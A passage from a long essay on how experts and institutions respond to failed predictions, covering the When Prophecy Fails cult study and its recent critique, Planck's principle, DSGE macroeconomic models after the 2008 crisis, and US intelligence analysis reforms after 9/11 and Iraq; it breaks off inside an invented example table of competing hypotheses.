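The best-known study of people defending a failed prediction is about a small religious group. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, who lived in a Chicago suburb, said that beings from space had told her of a great flood due on 21 December, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter sent observers to join the group under cover. They wanted to test the idea, as Lyman summarises it, that people with strong convictions will try harder to win converts after clear evidence that they are wrong.

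*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reports that when no flood came, Martin had a new message within hours, that the group's devotion had saved the world. Members who had been wary of publicity began calling newspapers and looking for recruits. Festinger's explanation became the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find it uncomfortable to hold conflicting beliefs, and change or add beliefs to reduce the discomfort. In this theory, recruiting helps because a doubtful belief is easier to keep when more people share it.

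In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, the independent scholar Thomas Kelly (2025) used newly unsealed archives to argue that Martin instead recanted, the group broke up and its attempts to recruit stopped. Kelly writes that the documents show members looking for converts well before the date of the flood, and that the recruiting was therefore not a response to failure. He also found that the researchers had fabricated psychic messages and interfered in a child-welfare investigation. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax of the story.

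*Alarm Bells Went Off*, The Debrief's news report on Kelly's article, says that he also drew on periodicals of the time, one author's original notes and the members' later lives. His evidence of misconduct seems to have met less resistance than his account of what the members believed. The Debrief, as quoted in SocraticGadfly's *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025), accepts that Kelly exposed many ethical breaches but adds that not everyone thinks his arguments completely overturn the book. Martin went on claiming to receive messages from space beings for decades under the name Sister Thedra, which complicates the claim that the group gave up its beliefs.

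The case is no longer good evidence that failed predictions make believers more zealous. It involved a single group, and some of its members were researchers who expected a particular result and helped bring it about. For the same reason, it is weak evidence that believers usually give up, although Kelly draws a broader conclusion of that kind in a companion paper, *Failed prophecies are fatal* (2025). The new message about the group's devotion shows that people can find an excuse even when a prediction had an exact date and an unmistakable outcome, but it doesn't show how many will accept such an excuse or for how long.

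Psychologists have also tested dissonance theory in laboratories, so the theory does not depend on the case of Martin's followers. In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith paid students either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a dull task was interesting, and those who received $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who received $20. Tetlock's studies are much better evidence of how experts behave than either the experiment or the case of Martin's followers, because he questioned many professionals about their own subjects and had their answers from before and after the event.

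### Planck's principle

The physicist Max Planck thought that argument rarely changes the minds of established scientists. He wrote that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. If he was right, a community may take decades to replace a failed framework.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happens to a field when a leading scientist dies early. A working-paper version describes the sample as 452 eminent academic life scientists who died at the peak of their abilities. Early deaths are useful for studying a scientist's influence because their timing has little to do with the state of the field. A scientist might retire because the interesting problems have run out, in which case a later fall in publications would not be evidence of that scientist's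 influence.

The economists assigned articles to each scientist's field by how closely related they were in content. They ignored who had worked together or been cited together, so that outsiders with no personal connection to the scientist could still count as entering the field. They then compared these fields with similar ones that had not lost a leading scientist.

After a star scientist died, the scientist's collaborators published far fewer articles in the field. Other researchers published 8.6% more on average, according to the 2015 version of the paper. These additional articles were disproportionately likely to become highly cited and drew on a different body of earlier research. Newcomers to the field were also more likely to have written them. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that star scientists tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long".

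This supports part of what Planck said. Outsiders seem reluctant to challenge a leader who is still alive, and some good work appears only after the leader has gone. But 8.6% is a modest increase, and most of the outsiders' articles would presumably have appeared anyway. The economists could not tell from article counts whether the scientist's surviving allies changed their minds or whether the newcomers had opposed the scientist's ideas. Citations also do not show that the new ideas were more accurate, since a field can attract fresh interest even if its old framework was not false.

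Planck blamed the slow acceptance of new ideas on opponents who could not be persuaded, but the economists found that intellectual, social and resource barriers discouraged outsiders from entering a field. Even after a death, outsiders entered only fields where the surviving researchers were less hostile to outside ideas. Journals and funders can lower some of these barriers while established researchers are still alive.

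Organisations can also bring in new people while the older experts are still working. Edge's *A Short Course in Superforecasting* (2015), the record of a class Tetlock gave, includes a remark that CIA analysts new to East Germany saw its collapse coming before the veterans did. This is a single anecdote about a success, and newcomers may well raise more false alarms, but it fits Tetlock's finding that knowing more about a subject can make hedgehogs less flexible.

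### Giving way too easily

A community that abandons its framework after every failure will throw away good ones. Suppose forecasters use a perfectly calibrated framework to make ten independent forecasts, each at 90%. If they drop the framework at the first failure, they have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of discarding it. If they wait for three failures out of ten, that chance falls to about 7%, but they would also keep a bad framework for longer.

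Tetlock found that, on average, even the foxes changed their views too little. Some individual experts may have changed theirs too much, which an average can hide.

He did find that foxes could be too open to new possibilities. In one exercise, experts first gave probabilities for simple outcomes, such as whether Quebec would secede. They then considered detailed scenarios leading to each outcome, with different election results, referendum votes and economic conditions, and gave each scenario a probability. The probabilities should add up to 1. They did for the simple outcomes, but for the detailed scenarios they added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among foxes, because imagining a scenario in detail had made it seem more likely.

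After imagining different scenarios, Tetlock's experts had to adjust their probabilities to add up to 1. Hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts. Foxes shifted towards the scenarios they had imagined, and their accuracy fell to about the level of the hedgehogs'. The exercise tested how experts reacted to imagined events, so it is only indirect evidence of how they respond to failed forecasts. Still, people who have just been badly surprised spend a lot of time imagining how it could happen again, and the most flexible people may be the most easily misled by what they imagine.

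More direct evidence comes from Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments. *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), by Pavel Atanasov, Tetlock and colleagues, reports that people who revised their probabilities in small steps were more accurate. But a large revision is sometimes right. The invented Soviet expert should have dropped from 80% to 50% at once, because by her own figures the party's fall was four times as likely if she was wrong as if she was right.

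Stubborn experts do less harm in a group if they are stubborn about different things. Collins notes that the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', and better than 95% of individual hedgehogs, because their extreme errors partly cancelled out. Tetlock's hedgehogs held many ideologies, but the economists who missed the recessions of 2008 and 2009 shared much the same framework, so averaging their forecasts could not remove the error.

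## Adding the missing parts to a model: macroeconomics after 2008

The economists who failed to forecast the recessions of 2008 and 2009 had expressed much of their shared framework in equations, as a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. "Dynamic" means people in the model plan ahead, "stochastic" means random shocks upset their plans, and "general equilibrium" means the markets for goods, labour and capital affect one another.

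Central banks mostly used these DSGE models to compare policies. *DSGE Forecasts of the Lost Recovery* (Cai, Del Negro and colleagues, 2018) reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York built one around 2004 but did not forecast with it until 2010. The bank's bad forecasts of 2008 therefore did not come from the model. Even so, the model is the best record of what macroeconomists took for granted when they made such forecasts.

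### The standard model before the crisis

In the version that became standard, one "representative" household stands for everybody. It decides how much to spend, save and invest, and it never reaches a borrowing limit, so the interest rate determines when it spends its income. If the rate falls, the household spends more now and less later.

Firms set their own prices but cannot change them whenever they like. In each period, chance decides which firms may choose a new price. Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt (2018), in *On DSGE Models*, estimate that US firms change prices every 2.3 quarters on average and that wages change about once a year. (Christiano and Eichenbaum helped to build the standard model, so they are defending their own work.) Because prices are sticky, a fall in spending mainly reduces output and jobs at first. Firms also look ahead when they set a price, which gives the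 model's equation for inflation. Leaving out minor terms, it is:

inflation now = *β* × expected inflation next quarter + *κ* × firms' costs now

Here *β* is slightly less than 1, and *κ* is smaller the stickier prices are. The central bank follows a rule:

interest rate = normal rate + *a* × (inflation − target) + *b* × (output − potential output)

Modellers usually start from a value of about 1.5 for *a*, so that the bank raises its rate by more than inflation has risen.

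Banks hardly appear in the model. The return that investors require on capital equals the central bank's interest rate plus a gap, and only a random shock can change the gap. An economist could use such a shock to describe a financial crisis afterwards, but no event inside the model, such as a fall in house prices, could cause one.

Economists also solved these models with linear approximations, in which a shock twice as large has twice the effect. These approximations work well for small disturbances, but they cannot represent a banking system that absorbs one loss easily and collapses after a slightly larger one.

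Christiano and colleagues accept that the models failed to signal the growing danger. They explain that modellers had left finance out partly because the American savings and loan crisis, the stock market crash of 1987 and the end of the technology bubble in 2001 had all done little damage to the wider economy. Some economists had already built DSGE models with credit markets, but these fitted the data hardly any better than the standard model did. Leaving credit out was reasonable on that evidence, but the evidence came from decades in which the United States and Western Europe had no financial crisis on the scale of 2008, so it could not show how such a crisis would affect the economy.

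Christiano and colleagues write that the overwhelming majority of academics, regulators and practitioners also did not realise how big the "shadow banking" sector had become. Shadow banks borrowed for short periods to buy long-term assets and had no deposit insurance. By 2006 they supplied a large part of American lending. US house prices had risen by a factor of about 2.5 since 1991, and many shadow banks held securities backed by mortgages. Even if economists had known the sector's true size, they could not have entered it in the standard model.

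### How Federal Reserve officials interpreted the warning signs

The sociologist Neil Fligstein and colleagues (2017) studied how the same framework affected the Federal Open Market Committee, the Federal Reserve body that sets US interest rates. They analysed the texts of its meetings from 2000 to 2008. According to a summary by Levy and colleagues, they found that committee members tended to interpret disturbing news favourably. Members also relied mainly on macroeconomic theory, which limited their ability to connect housing foreclosures with the financial products that banks had built out of mortgages. On 16 September 2008, the day after Lehman Brothers failed, the committee's statement still listed the risk of higher inflation as a significant concern, alongside the risk to growth.

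Meeting records are good evidence of how officials reasoned, but weaker evidence that macroeconomic theory caused the mistake. Most bankers and regulators missed the danger too, and few of them can have been thinking in terms of DSGE models. The study does help explain why the warnings had so little effect. The officials knew about the foreclosures, but their framework gave them no reason to think that mortgage losses could stop lending throughout the economy.

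### Financial frictions

After the crisis, modellers gave most of their attention to financial frictions, which are obstacles that make it costly or impossible for borrowers to get funds. Some frictions come from the borrowers. Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist had published the best-known model of this kind, the "financial accelerator", in 1999. It replaces the unexplained gap between interest rates with an equation, which in simplified form is:

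credit spread = *z* × (value of firms' capital − owners' wealth) + risk shock

Both the value of capital and the owners' wealth are in logarithms, so the bracket measures how heavily firms depend on debt. If the price of capital falls, the owners' wealth falls by a larger percentage, because their debts stay the same. Lenders then charge a higher spread, firms invest less, and the price of capital falls further.

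In 2014, Christiano and two other economists used a model like this to look for the causes of ordinary recessions. They attributed 60% of the variation in US business cycles to changes in how risky individual firms were. Earlier economists had attributed about 50% to shocks to the production of new capital, but that share dropped to 13% in the newer study, mainly because it included financial data such as stock prices. Problems in producing capital would make stock prices rise in a recession, but they usually fall. The earlier economists chose the wrong cause partly because they left out the data that counted against it.

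Other frictions arise inside the banks. In a model Gertler and Nobuhiro Kiyotaki published in 2015, shadow banks have to keep replacing short-term loans as they fall due, and lenders' expectations about whether other lenders will renew can be self-fulfilling. If every lender renews, the banks keep operating. But a lender who expects all the others to refuse should refuse too, because the banks would have to sell all their assets at once, at fire-sale prices, and might not be able to repay her.

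Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a simple balance sheet:

| | Before house prices fell | After house prices fell |
|---|---|---|
| Assets at normal prices | 120 | 110 |
| Debts | 100 | 100 |
| Net worth at normal prices | 20 | 10 |
| Assets in a fire sale | more than 100 | 95 |
| Net worth in a fire sale | above zero | −5 |

At the start, the banks can repay every lender even in a panic, so no lender has a reason to join one and a run cannot happen. After their assets lose 10 in value, the banks are still solvent at normal prices, but a fire sale would bring in only 95 against debts of 100. A lender who fears that the others will withdraw is therefore right to withdraw too.

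The fire sale in the second column costs the banks 15. If it always cost 15, a run would become possible once assets fell below 115. A drop from 120 to 116 would do almost no harm, while a further drop to 114 could bring down the whole system. A linear approximation leaves out this kind of threshold.

The model shows that a run is possible but doesn't predict when one will start. Gertler and Kiyotaki assumed that the probability of a run is proportional to what lenders would lose, so if lenders are owed 100, a fire-sale value of 90 would make a run twice as likely as a value of 95. They also assumed that everyone knows what can happen in a crisis and how likely it is. Christiano and colleagues find this second assumption implausible for an event that happens two or three times a century, and they describe such models as "still in their infancy".

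### The zero lower bound

In December 2008 the Federal Reserve cut its interest rate almost to zero. Central banks cannot go far below that, because people can hold cash instead of accepting a negative rate. The interest-rate rule in the standard model has no such floor, and after 2008 it produced a rate below zero. In *DSGE Model-Based Forecasting*, Del Negro and Schorfheide (2012) show that when economists use a linear model of this kind to explain the recession, it attributes part of the slump to unexpectedly tight monetary policy, as if the Fed had chosen to keep its rate too high.

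Modellers quickly added the zero floor on interest rates, since economists had worked out much of the theory around 2000, and Paul Krugman had written about the problem in 1998 with Japan in mind. Adding the floor changed some of the policy advice drawn from the models. In normal times, an extra dollar of government spending typically raises output in these models by less than a dollar, because the spending pushes up inflation, the central bank raises interest rates, and households and firms cut back. When the rate is stuck at zero, higher inflation makes borrowing cheaper in real terms, so private spending rises as well. In a 2011 study by Christiano, Eichenbaum and Sergio Rebelo, an extra dollar of government spending then raised output by much more than a dollar.

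A central bank that cannot cut its rate can still promise to keep it low for longer than usual, a policy called forward guidance. In the standard model, such promises have implausibly large effects because the household plans far ahead and can borrow freely, so it responds strongly today to an interest rate several years away. Economists called this the forward guidance puzzle, and it led some of them to question how the model represents households.

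### Households that differ in wealth

Many real households have little or no savings and cannot borrow more. A lower interest rate gives them little reason to spend earlier, because they already spend what they have. Household-level evidence counts strongly against the standard model on this point.

Greg Kaplan, Benjamin Moll and Giovanni Violante are among the economists who have replaced the representative household with many households whose incomes vary and who often cannot borrow. In their model, only a small group responds directly to a cut in the interest rate. Most of the effect comes later, as that group's spending becomes other people's income. Total spending may change by about as much as in the old model, but the change now depends on who has savings and who has debts.

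This repair removed the representative household, an assumption that many critics had considered part of the core. The rest of the framework survived, so the assumption was auxiliary by the definitions used here. Most of the repaired models still assume that people plan ahead as well as they can, with correct beliefs about how the economy works, and that slumps begin with an outside shock.

### A forecast made after the event

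Equations written to fit a known crisis get no credit under Lakatos's test. In *Inflation in the Great Recession and New Keynesian Models*, Del Negro, Giannoni and Schorfheide (2014) used only parts that economists had made public before 2008. They added the financial accelerator to the standard model and estimated its parameters from data for 1964 to September 2008. They then supplied the Federal Reserve's interest rate and the credit spread for the last quarter of 2008, measuring the spread as the gap between the yields on medium-grade corporate bonds and ten-year government bonds.

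From this information, the model forecast a deep slump and a very slow recovery. Its forecast of output for the third quarter of 2012, nearly four years ahead, was close to the actual level. It also forecast that inflation would stay near 1% a year. This contradicted the argument of critics such as Robert Hall that models of this type imply falling prices whenever unemployment stays high. An older kind of inflation equation did wrongly forecast that prices would fall, by about 2% a year, even when given the actual unemployment figures.

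The model avoided the mistake because its firms expect their costs to recover, so they do not cut prices much. It badly overestimated those costs over the period, but when Del Negro and colleagues put in the actual path of costs, the inflation forecast fell only a little.

The result also relies on very sticky prices. Del Negro and colleagues estimate that firms reconsider their prices only every 7.7 quarters, or nearly two years. Christiano and colleagues give a two-year gap between price changes as their example of a number that conflicts with evidence from individual firms. Del Negro and colleagues reply that prices in their model still change every quarter, because firms adjust them automatically for past inflation. The reply is fair, but they have saved the forecast by relying on another auxiliary assumption, the automatic adjustment, which needs its own evidence.

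### How much the credit spread gave away

By December 2008 everyone in finance knew that something terrible had happened, and the spread had jumped because investors expected firms to fail. Including the spread in the model's data therefore comes close to including the news of the crisis itself. Del Negro and Schorfheide's earlier paper shows how much the spread mattered, because they ran several versions of the model using only the data that forecasters had at the time. They compared the results with the Blue Chip survey, an average of private forecasts.

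| Forecast dated 10 January 2009 | Growth in the last quarter of 2008 |
|---|---|
| Standard model, data to September | +0.5% |
| With financial frictions, data to September | 0% |
| With frictions, plus the spread and interest rate for October to December | about −1.3% |
| Blue Chip survey | about −1.3% |
| What happened | about −1.7% |

These are changes over a single quarter, so the actual fall was equivalent to nearly 7% a year. The standard model missed it by 2.2 percentage points. Adding financial frictions removed 0.5 points of that error, and adding the latest financial data removed another 1.3. The quarter had also ended by 10 January, although the official growth figure had not come out.

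On the New York Fed's blog, Del Negro, Herbst and Schorfheide explain why three months made such a difference. Lehman failed on 15 September, too late to affect the average spread for July to September much. They conclude, correctly, that a structural model can forecast decently if it has the right information. But the standard model had no equation that used the spread, so the information would have helped little without the repair.

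A statistician could use the spread to forecast without any theory of banking. Gilchrist and Egon Zakrajšek did roughly that, with a different measure of spreads, and their results were consistent with those of the DSGE model. A forecast is weak evidence for the theory behind it if a simple correlation could have produced the same forecast.

The forecasts from July 2008, two months before Lehman failed, are better evidence. The models with frictions predicted growth of about zero in the last quarter of 2008, which was much too high. But their 90% forecast range extended far enough down that the actual figure fell just outside it. Unlike the Blue Chip forecasters, the models did not predict a strong rebound in 2009.

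Del Negro and Schorfheide compared the accuracy of two models, one with financial frictions and one without, on forecasts going back to the early 1990s. The model without frictions did better on average, and the order reversed only in the crisis. Anyone choosing between the two in 2007 by past accuracy would have left the frictions out, as nearly everyone did. The economists who chose the model with frictions in 2012 already knew which kind of recession it had to forecast. The framework could have handled the crisis, since the parts existed before 2008, but its users might not have chosen those parts in time.

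The standard model's stated uncertainty was wrong in two ways. Its ranges for output growth were too wide in the calm years, because the data used to estimate it included the more turbulent period before 1984. Even so, the fall at the end of 2008 was far outside the model's likely range as of October 2007.

### The New York Fed's record from 2011

The New York Fed added financial frictions to its model in 2010, a step its economists by then considered overdue. They began forecasting with it regularly in 2011, and nobody could adjust those forecasts afterwards. Cai and colleagues measured the accuracy of the forecasts made from March 2011 to March 2016.

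In early 2011 the Federal Reserve's policymakers projected a fairly quick recovery, with growth above 4%. The model forecast a slow one, and growth up to 2013 was much closer to the model's figures. Over the five years, its growth forecasts were about as accurate as the Blue Chip average, which is impressive for a single model because an average of many forecasts usually beats most of the forecasts in it. The model's forecasts were clearly better than the policymakers' median projection two to four years ahead, and slightly worse for the current year.

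The model did less well on inflation. Professional forecasters were somewhat more accurate, and in the later years the model tended to forecast too little inflation, while the policymakers forecast too much.

Cai and colleagues also compared forecasts from models with and without the financial frictions, and found that the frictions were a major reason for the good growth forecasts. In the models with frictions, damage to firms' finances takes years to repair, so output recovers slowly.

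But the record is short. Only 19 of the model's forecasts could be matched with Blue Chip surveys, and only six reached four years ahead. The forecasts also overlap, and nearly all test the same claim, that the recovery from this one crisis would be slow. As with the 62 recessions, they amount to little more than one success. The economists also gave the model the staff's estimate of growth in the current quarter and financial markets' expectations of interest rates, so some of its short-range accuracy came from those inputs. The record ends well before the inflation of 2021–22, when forecasters made a very different kind of error.

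### The dispute over rebuilding macroeconomics

The Nobel-winning economist Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2017 that the DSGE approach was the wrong place to start. Christiano and colleagues quote him at length and answer him point by point, calling his criticisms uninformed. The strength of each reply depends on when the models it cites were built.

| Stiglitz's complaint | The reply | Models cited date from |
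|---|---|---|
| The models before the crisis had no financial frictions and no households short of cash | Several of them did | 1997–2007 |
| They cannot explain how a moderate shock causes a large slump | Models of bank runs and risky firms do | 2014–2016 |
| Economists can solve the large ones only for small shocks | Newer methods handle large ones | mostly 2016–2018 |
| They treat everyone as a single household | The newest models do not | mostly 2016–2018 |

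On the first point, Stiglitz was wrong about what economists had published but closer to the truth about what they used, since Christiano and colleagues themselves say that modellers had emphasised other frictions. The other replies rely on work done after the crisis. They are good answers to anyone who thinks DSGE models cannot be repaired, but also imply that the models of 2007 needed repair.

The defenders add that policymakers have "voted with their collective feet" by continuing to use DSGE models. This is weak support, because central banks were already using them before 2008. Their continued use may also reflect a lack of alternatives, and Christiano and colleagues say there is no credible one.

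They doubt that the next generation of models will forecast the time and nature of the next crisis. That is honest, but it means that missing another crisis would hardly count against the framework. They also suggest using a model to calculate the probability of a bank run from the current state of the economy, which would be easier to check. Economists could publish that probability every quarter and give it a Brier score. With so few crises in a century, the scores would take a long time to mean much, although a model that gave high probabilities in quiet years would soon score badly.

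Other critics wanted to keep the framework but change more of it. David Vines and Samuel Wills, who led an Oxford project on rebuilding macroeconomic theory, reported in 2018 on what a group of leading economists thought the standard model needed. They recommended four changes: more emphasis on financial frictions, limits on the assumption of rational expectations, households and firms that differ from one another, and a better account of how individuals make decisions. They expected macroeconomics to evolve and allow more kinds of model, but not to undergo a paradigm shift in Kuhn's sense.

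By 2018, modellers had made much progress in adding financial frictions and differences between households, but they had done least to replace rational expectations, the assumption closest to the core of their models. Rational expectations are harder to give up because economists use them to work out almost everything that people in the model do. A modeller who lets people's beliefs be mistaken also has to choose among the many ways they could be mistaken. Christiano and colleagues mention several approaches, including people who learn from experience and people who think only a few steps ahead, and say they don't know which will prevail.

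### What economists wrote about after the crisis

Two groups of researchers have tried to measure how much the crisis changed economics, and they seem to disagree. In *The Focus of Academic Economics*, Aigner, Aistleitner and colleagues (2018) collected 443,424 articles from 417 journals and compared those from 2001–2006 with those from 2008–2013. Of the 15 most common keywords before the crisis, 13 were still in the top 15 afterwards, while "financial crisis" rose from 132nd place to 12th. Across all keywords, the correlation between how often economists used them in the two periods was 0.922, where 1 would mean exactly the same pattern. Of the roughly 400 most cited articles, 251 were the same in both periods. Aigner and colleagues concluded that the crisis, unlike the Great Depression of the 1930s, had led to no major change in theory.

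Levy and colleagues examined 14,270 working papers that the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American network of leading economists, issued from 1999 to 2016. They counted how many used the word "crisis" or "crises" in the first five paragraphs. The share averaged 8.3% up to 2007 and 13.5% from 2008, with a peak of 17.8% in 2011. They describe economists as "slow to see" but "fast to act". Papers on sudden stops in lending to developing countries dwindled, and papers on short-term borrowing by shadow banks appeared. Attention to crises grew most among specialists in asset prices and corporate finance, who had hardly mentioned them before.

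The two sets of figures are compatible. "Financial crisis" was a keyword in about one article in 500 before 2008. Its share then quadrupled but stayed below 1%, and a change that small barely affects a correlation across tens of thousands of keywords. Most economists study subjects such as trade, wages or schooling and had no particular reason to switch. Even among the working papers, more than 86% of those issued after 2007 did not mention a crisis in their opening paragraphs.

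The samples differ as well. Working papers come out quickly and are mostly by prominent economists at American universities. Journal articles can take years to appear, so many from 2008 and 2009 must have been finished before Lehman failed. Aigner and colleagues also had to leave the *American Economic Review* and several other leading journals out of the keyword comparison because the journals' entries had no keywords.

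Neither study measures theory directly. An economist who adds a bank run to a DSGE model may give the article the keywords "monetary policy" and "business cycles", as she would have in 2005. Aigner and colleagues would count her work as continuity, but Levy and colleagues would count it as change if she mentions the crisis in her introduction. In fact she has kept the core of the framework and added a missing part, as most macroeconomists who worked on these models did.

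Aigner and colleagues have other evidence that the core survived. They looked for citations of Hyman Minsky, an American economist who had argued that long periods of calm encourage risky borrowing and so lead to crises, even without a shock from outside the financial system. Across all the journals, economists cited two of his books somewhat more after 2008, but in the five most prestigious journals they did not cite them at all.

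## Changing the rules of analysis: US intelligence after 9/11 and Iraq

The US intelligence agencies' framework consisted mostly of beliefs about particular adversaries and habits of checking and writing analysis. They had no model they could repair by adding equations, as economists could after 2008. Reformers concentrated on the habits because better beliefs about Saddam Hussein would not have helped with the next adversary.

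### What the two commissions blamed

The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of its 2004 report, blames the attacks on failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. In 1995, US intelligence agencies issued a national estimate that predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States and listed Wall Street and civil aviation among the weak points. Their six-page update in 1997 mentioned bin Laden in three sentences and did not name al Qaeda. They completed no further national estimate on terrorism before the attacks. Officials who saw bin Laden as a new kind of danger therefore never had to debate this with those who considered him a nuisance.

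The commission also criticised analysts for not using their own methods. Since Pearl Harbor, the agencies had developed a procedure for avoiding surprise attacks. It required analysts to imagine how an enemy might attack, list the signs of preparation, have collectors look for those signs, and prompt officials to defend against the attack. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center never did this for hijacked aircraft. The commission believed that doing so would soon have shown that al Qaeda needed a suicidal pilot who could fly a large jet, and that suspicious flight training was therefore a sign to watch for. In August 2001 the CIA's director received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", about a man arrested in Minnesota, but it had no effect on the warnings.

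In 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration did imagine a suicide hijacking, but they judged it unlikely because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners. Their mistake was to assume, without testing it, that al Qaeda would want to bargain.

The WMD Commission, reporting in March 2005, thought intelligence analysts had gone too far beyond their evidence on Iraq. Their assumptions about Saddam were reasonable at first but became so fixed that no evidence could count against them. The agencies had gathered little of value from spies and satellites, and they did not tell policymakers how little they had. The commission wrote that an estimate resting openly on Saddam's past conduct would still have been wrong, but "far more defensible". It also found that CIA officials had failed to pass on serious doubts about "Curveball", a crucial source on biological weapons,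 before Secretary of State Colin Powell made the case against Iraq at the United Nations.

Both commissions' reports support asking analysts to state their assumptions and consider what else could be true. Analysts could not satisfy both commissions by becoming generally bolder or more cautious. The WMD Commission's chapter *Analysis* says that analysts had difficulty stating their assumptions and explaining their logic. It recommends competing analyses from different agencies, training throughout analysts' careers and regular post-mortems on finished reports.

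### Jervis's objections to the inquiries

The political scientist Robert Jervis reviewed the American and British inquiries into the Iraq failure and found political bias and excessive hindsight in them. In the late 1970s he had studied for the CIA why its analysts took so long to recognise that Iran's shah could lose power, and he saw some of the same errors over Iraq. He thought neither the analysts nor their investigators had followed good social science, because they had not tested alternative hypotheses or compared cases, and had ignored negative evidence.

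Inquiries usually examine only failures, so their findings need to be compared with successful estimates. Suppose investigators find that 80% of failed estimates relied on an unquestioned assumption. If 80% of successful estimates did too, relying on unquestioned assumptions does not explain the failures. Jervis later pointed out that few people would have noticed that the intelligence expressed too much certainty if Saddam had turned out to have active weapons programmes.

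The WMD Commission examined a success, the agencies' correct assessment of Libya's nuclear and chemical programmes. But it credited that mainly to new ways of collecting intelligence, so the case offers little evidence of whether analysts working on Libya had questioned their assumptions more than those working on Iraq.

The 9/11 Commission warned readers about hindsight but was still influenced by it. Analysts in 2000 could have considered how al Qaeda might use hijacked airliners, but they would have needed to do the same for truck bombs, boats, poisons and much else. Clarke told the commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among tens of thousands of warnings.

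If Jervis is right, the reforms corrected habits that may not have caused the failures. The reforms could still have improved analysis, but the inquiries could not establish that, so the reforms needed testing.

### The 2004 act and Directive 203

Congress passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* before the WMD Commission had finished its work. The act created a Director of National Intelligence, with an office known as ODNI, to oversee the agencies. The director must have someone ensure that agencies conduct "alternative analysis" where appropriate, which means deliberately challenging a report's conclusions. Someone who takes no part in writing the reports must also review them. These reviewers should check how well analysts describe their sources, express uncertainty, separate intelligence from assumptions and include alternatives.

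ODNI turned these aims into rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007. The current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets nine standards for how analysts work and write. Analysts should describe the quality of their sources, including possible bias or deception. When an argument depends on an assumption, they should state it, explain what follows if it is wrong, and, where appropriate, name evidence that would change their judgment. They should assess plausible alternatives and say when a judgment differs from earlier reports.

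The directive also gives fixed meanings to words of probability:

| Permitted terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from probability and describes how good the basis for a judgment is, including the sources and the analyst's understanding of the subject. Someone who has examined a coin can be highly confident that it has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst may think an invasion is likely but have low confidence in that judgment because it depends on one informant. Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence because readers confuse them.

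Under these rules, the 2002 estimate could still have said that Iraq "probably" had chemical weapons. But it would have had to explain prominently that analysts knew little about the stockpile and were relying on what Saddam had done before, and to discuss the possibility that he had destroyed it. The judgment might have been just as wrong, but policymakers would have had a better idea of how much to trust it.

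The wording would also have made the judgment easier to score, though only roughly. "Probably" means 55–80%, so its Brier score would have been between 0.30 and 0.64. Under the directive's accuracy standard, analysts should not avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong. The directive notes that clear language makes it possible to assess accuracy later, but it does not require anyone to do so.

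### How the agencies received the rules

Thomas Fingar, who led the reform of analysis at ODNI from 2005 to 2008, recalls that the agencies found the act "unwanted and unloved". Analysts resented being blamed for an estimate that most of them had not worked on. *From Mandate to Results* (Fingar 2024) describes most of the required standards as repackaged methods that analysts across the agencies already used, consciously or not. If so, a lack of good rules can't have been the main problem in 2002, though analysts may have needed more training and checking to follow them.

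Fingar's office set up a joint course for new analysts, which the smaller agencies generally welcomed and one of the largest strongly resisted. It also reviewed the agencies' reports on selected topics. Congress wanted an annual account of the results, and Fingar combined the results from all the agencies so that nobody could compare them. Each agency received its own results privately, with an offer of help. This arrangement probably made the agencies more willing to cooperate, but it also prevented Congress from seeing which of them were doing badly.

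President George W. Bush credited Fingar with restoring his confidence in the agencies' analysis, which Fingar counts as a success. That confidence mattered because analysis is useless if nobody reads it. But it is weak evidence that the analysis had improved, because policymakers had also trusted the estimate on Iraq.

Tortorella's *Under Pressure*, which draws on interviews with Fingar and two other former officials, describes an internal CIA investigation after Iraq. It found that collectors sometimes protected an informant's identity by telling analysts that information came from three sources when one person had supplied all of it. If each report doubles the odds of a hypothesis relative to its rival, an analyst who believes she has three independent reports will multiply the odds by eight when she should only double them. To correct this, the CIA began holding regular meetings at which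 collectors had to be specific about their sources.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

After Iraq, the agencies also made much more use of structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures for organising or challenging an argument. An analyst might list and question the assumptions behind a judgment, or two teams might argue for opposite conclusions. The text of the 2004 act requires only alternative analysis where appropriate, though some scholars say the act made the techniques compulsory. They did become a standard part of analysts' training.

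The best-known structured analytic technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The analyst lists every plausible hypothesis across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. She rates each piece of evidence against each hypothesis, from −2 for highly inconsistent to +2 for highly consistent. She adds up only the negative ratings, and the hypothesis with the total closest to zero ranks first. The reasoning is that evidence for one hypothesis often fits its rivals equally well, so evidence against a hypothesis is more useful.

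For example, an analyst in early 2003 might use it to assess whether Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories, as Curveball claimed. The analyst and the ratings are invented.

| Evidence | Iraq is making them | Iraq stopped but wants its enemies to believe it has them | Iraq stopped and wants sanctions lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saddam obstructs inspectors | +2 | +1 | −2 |
| Curveball describes mobile factories | +2 | −2 | −2 |
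| Iraq officially denies having the weapons | 0 | −1 | +2 |
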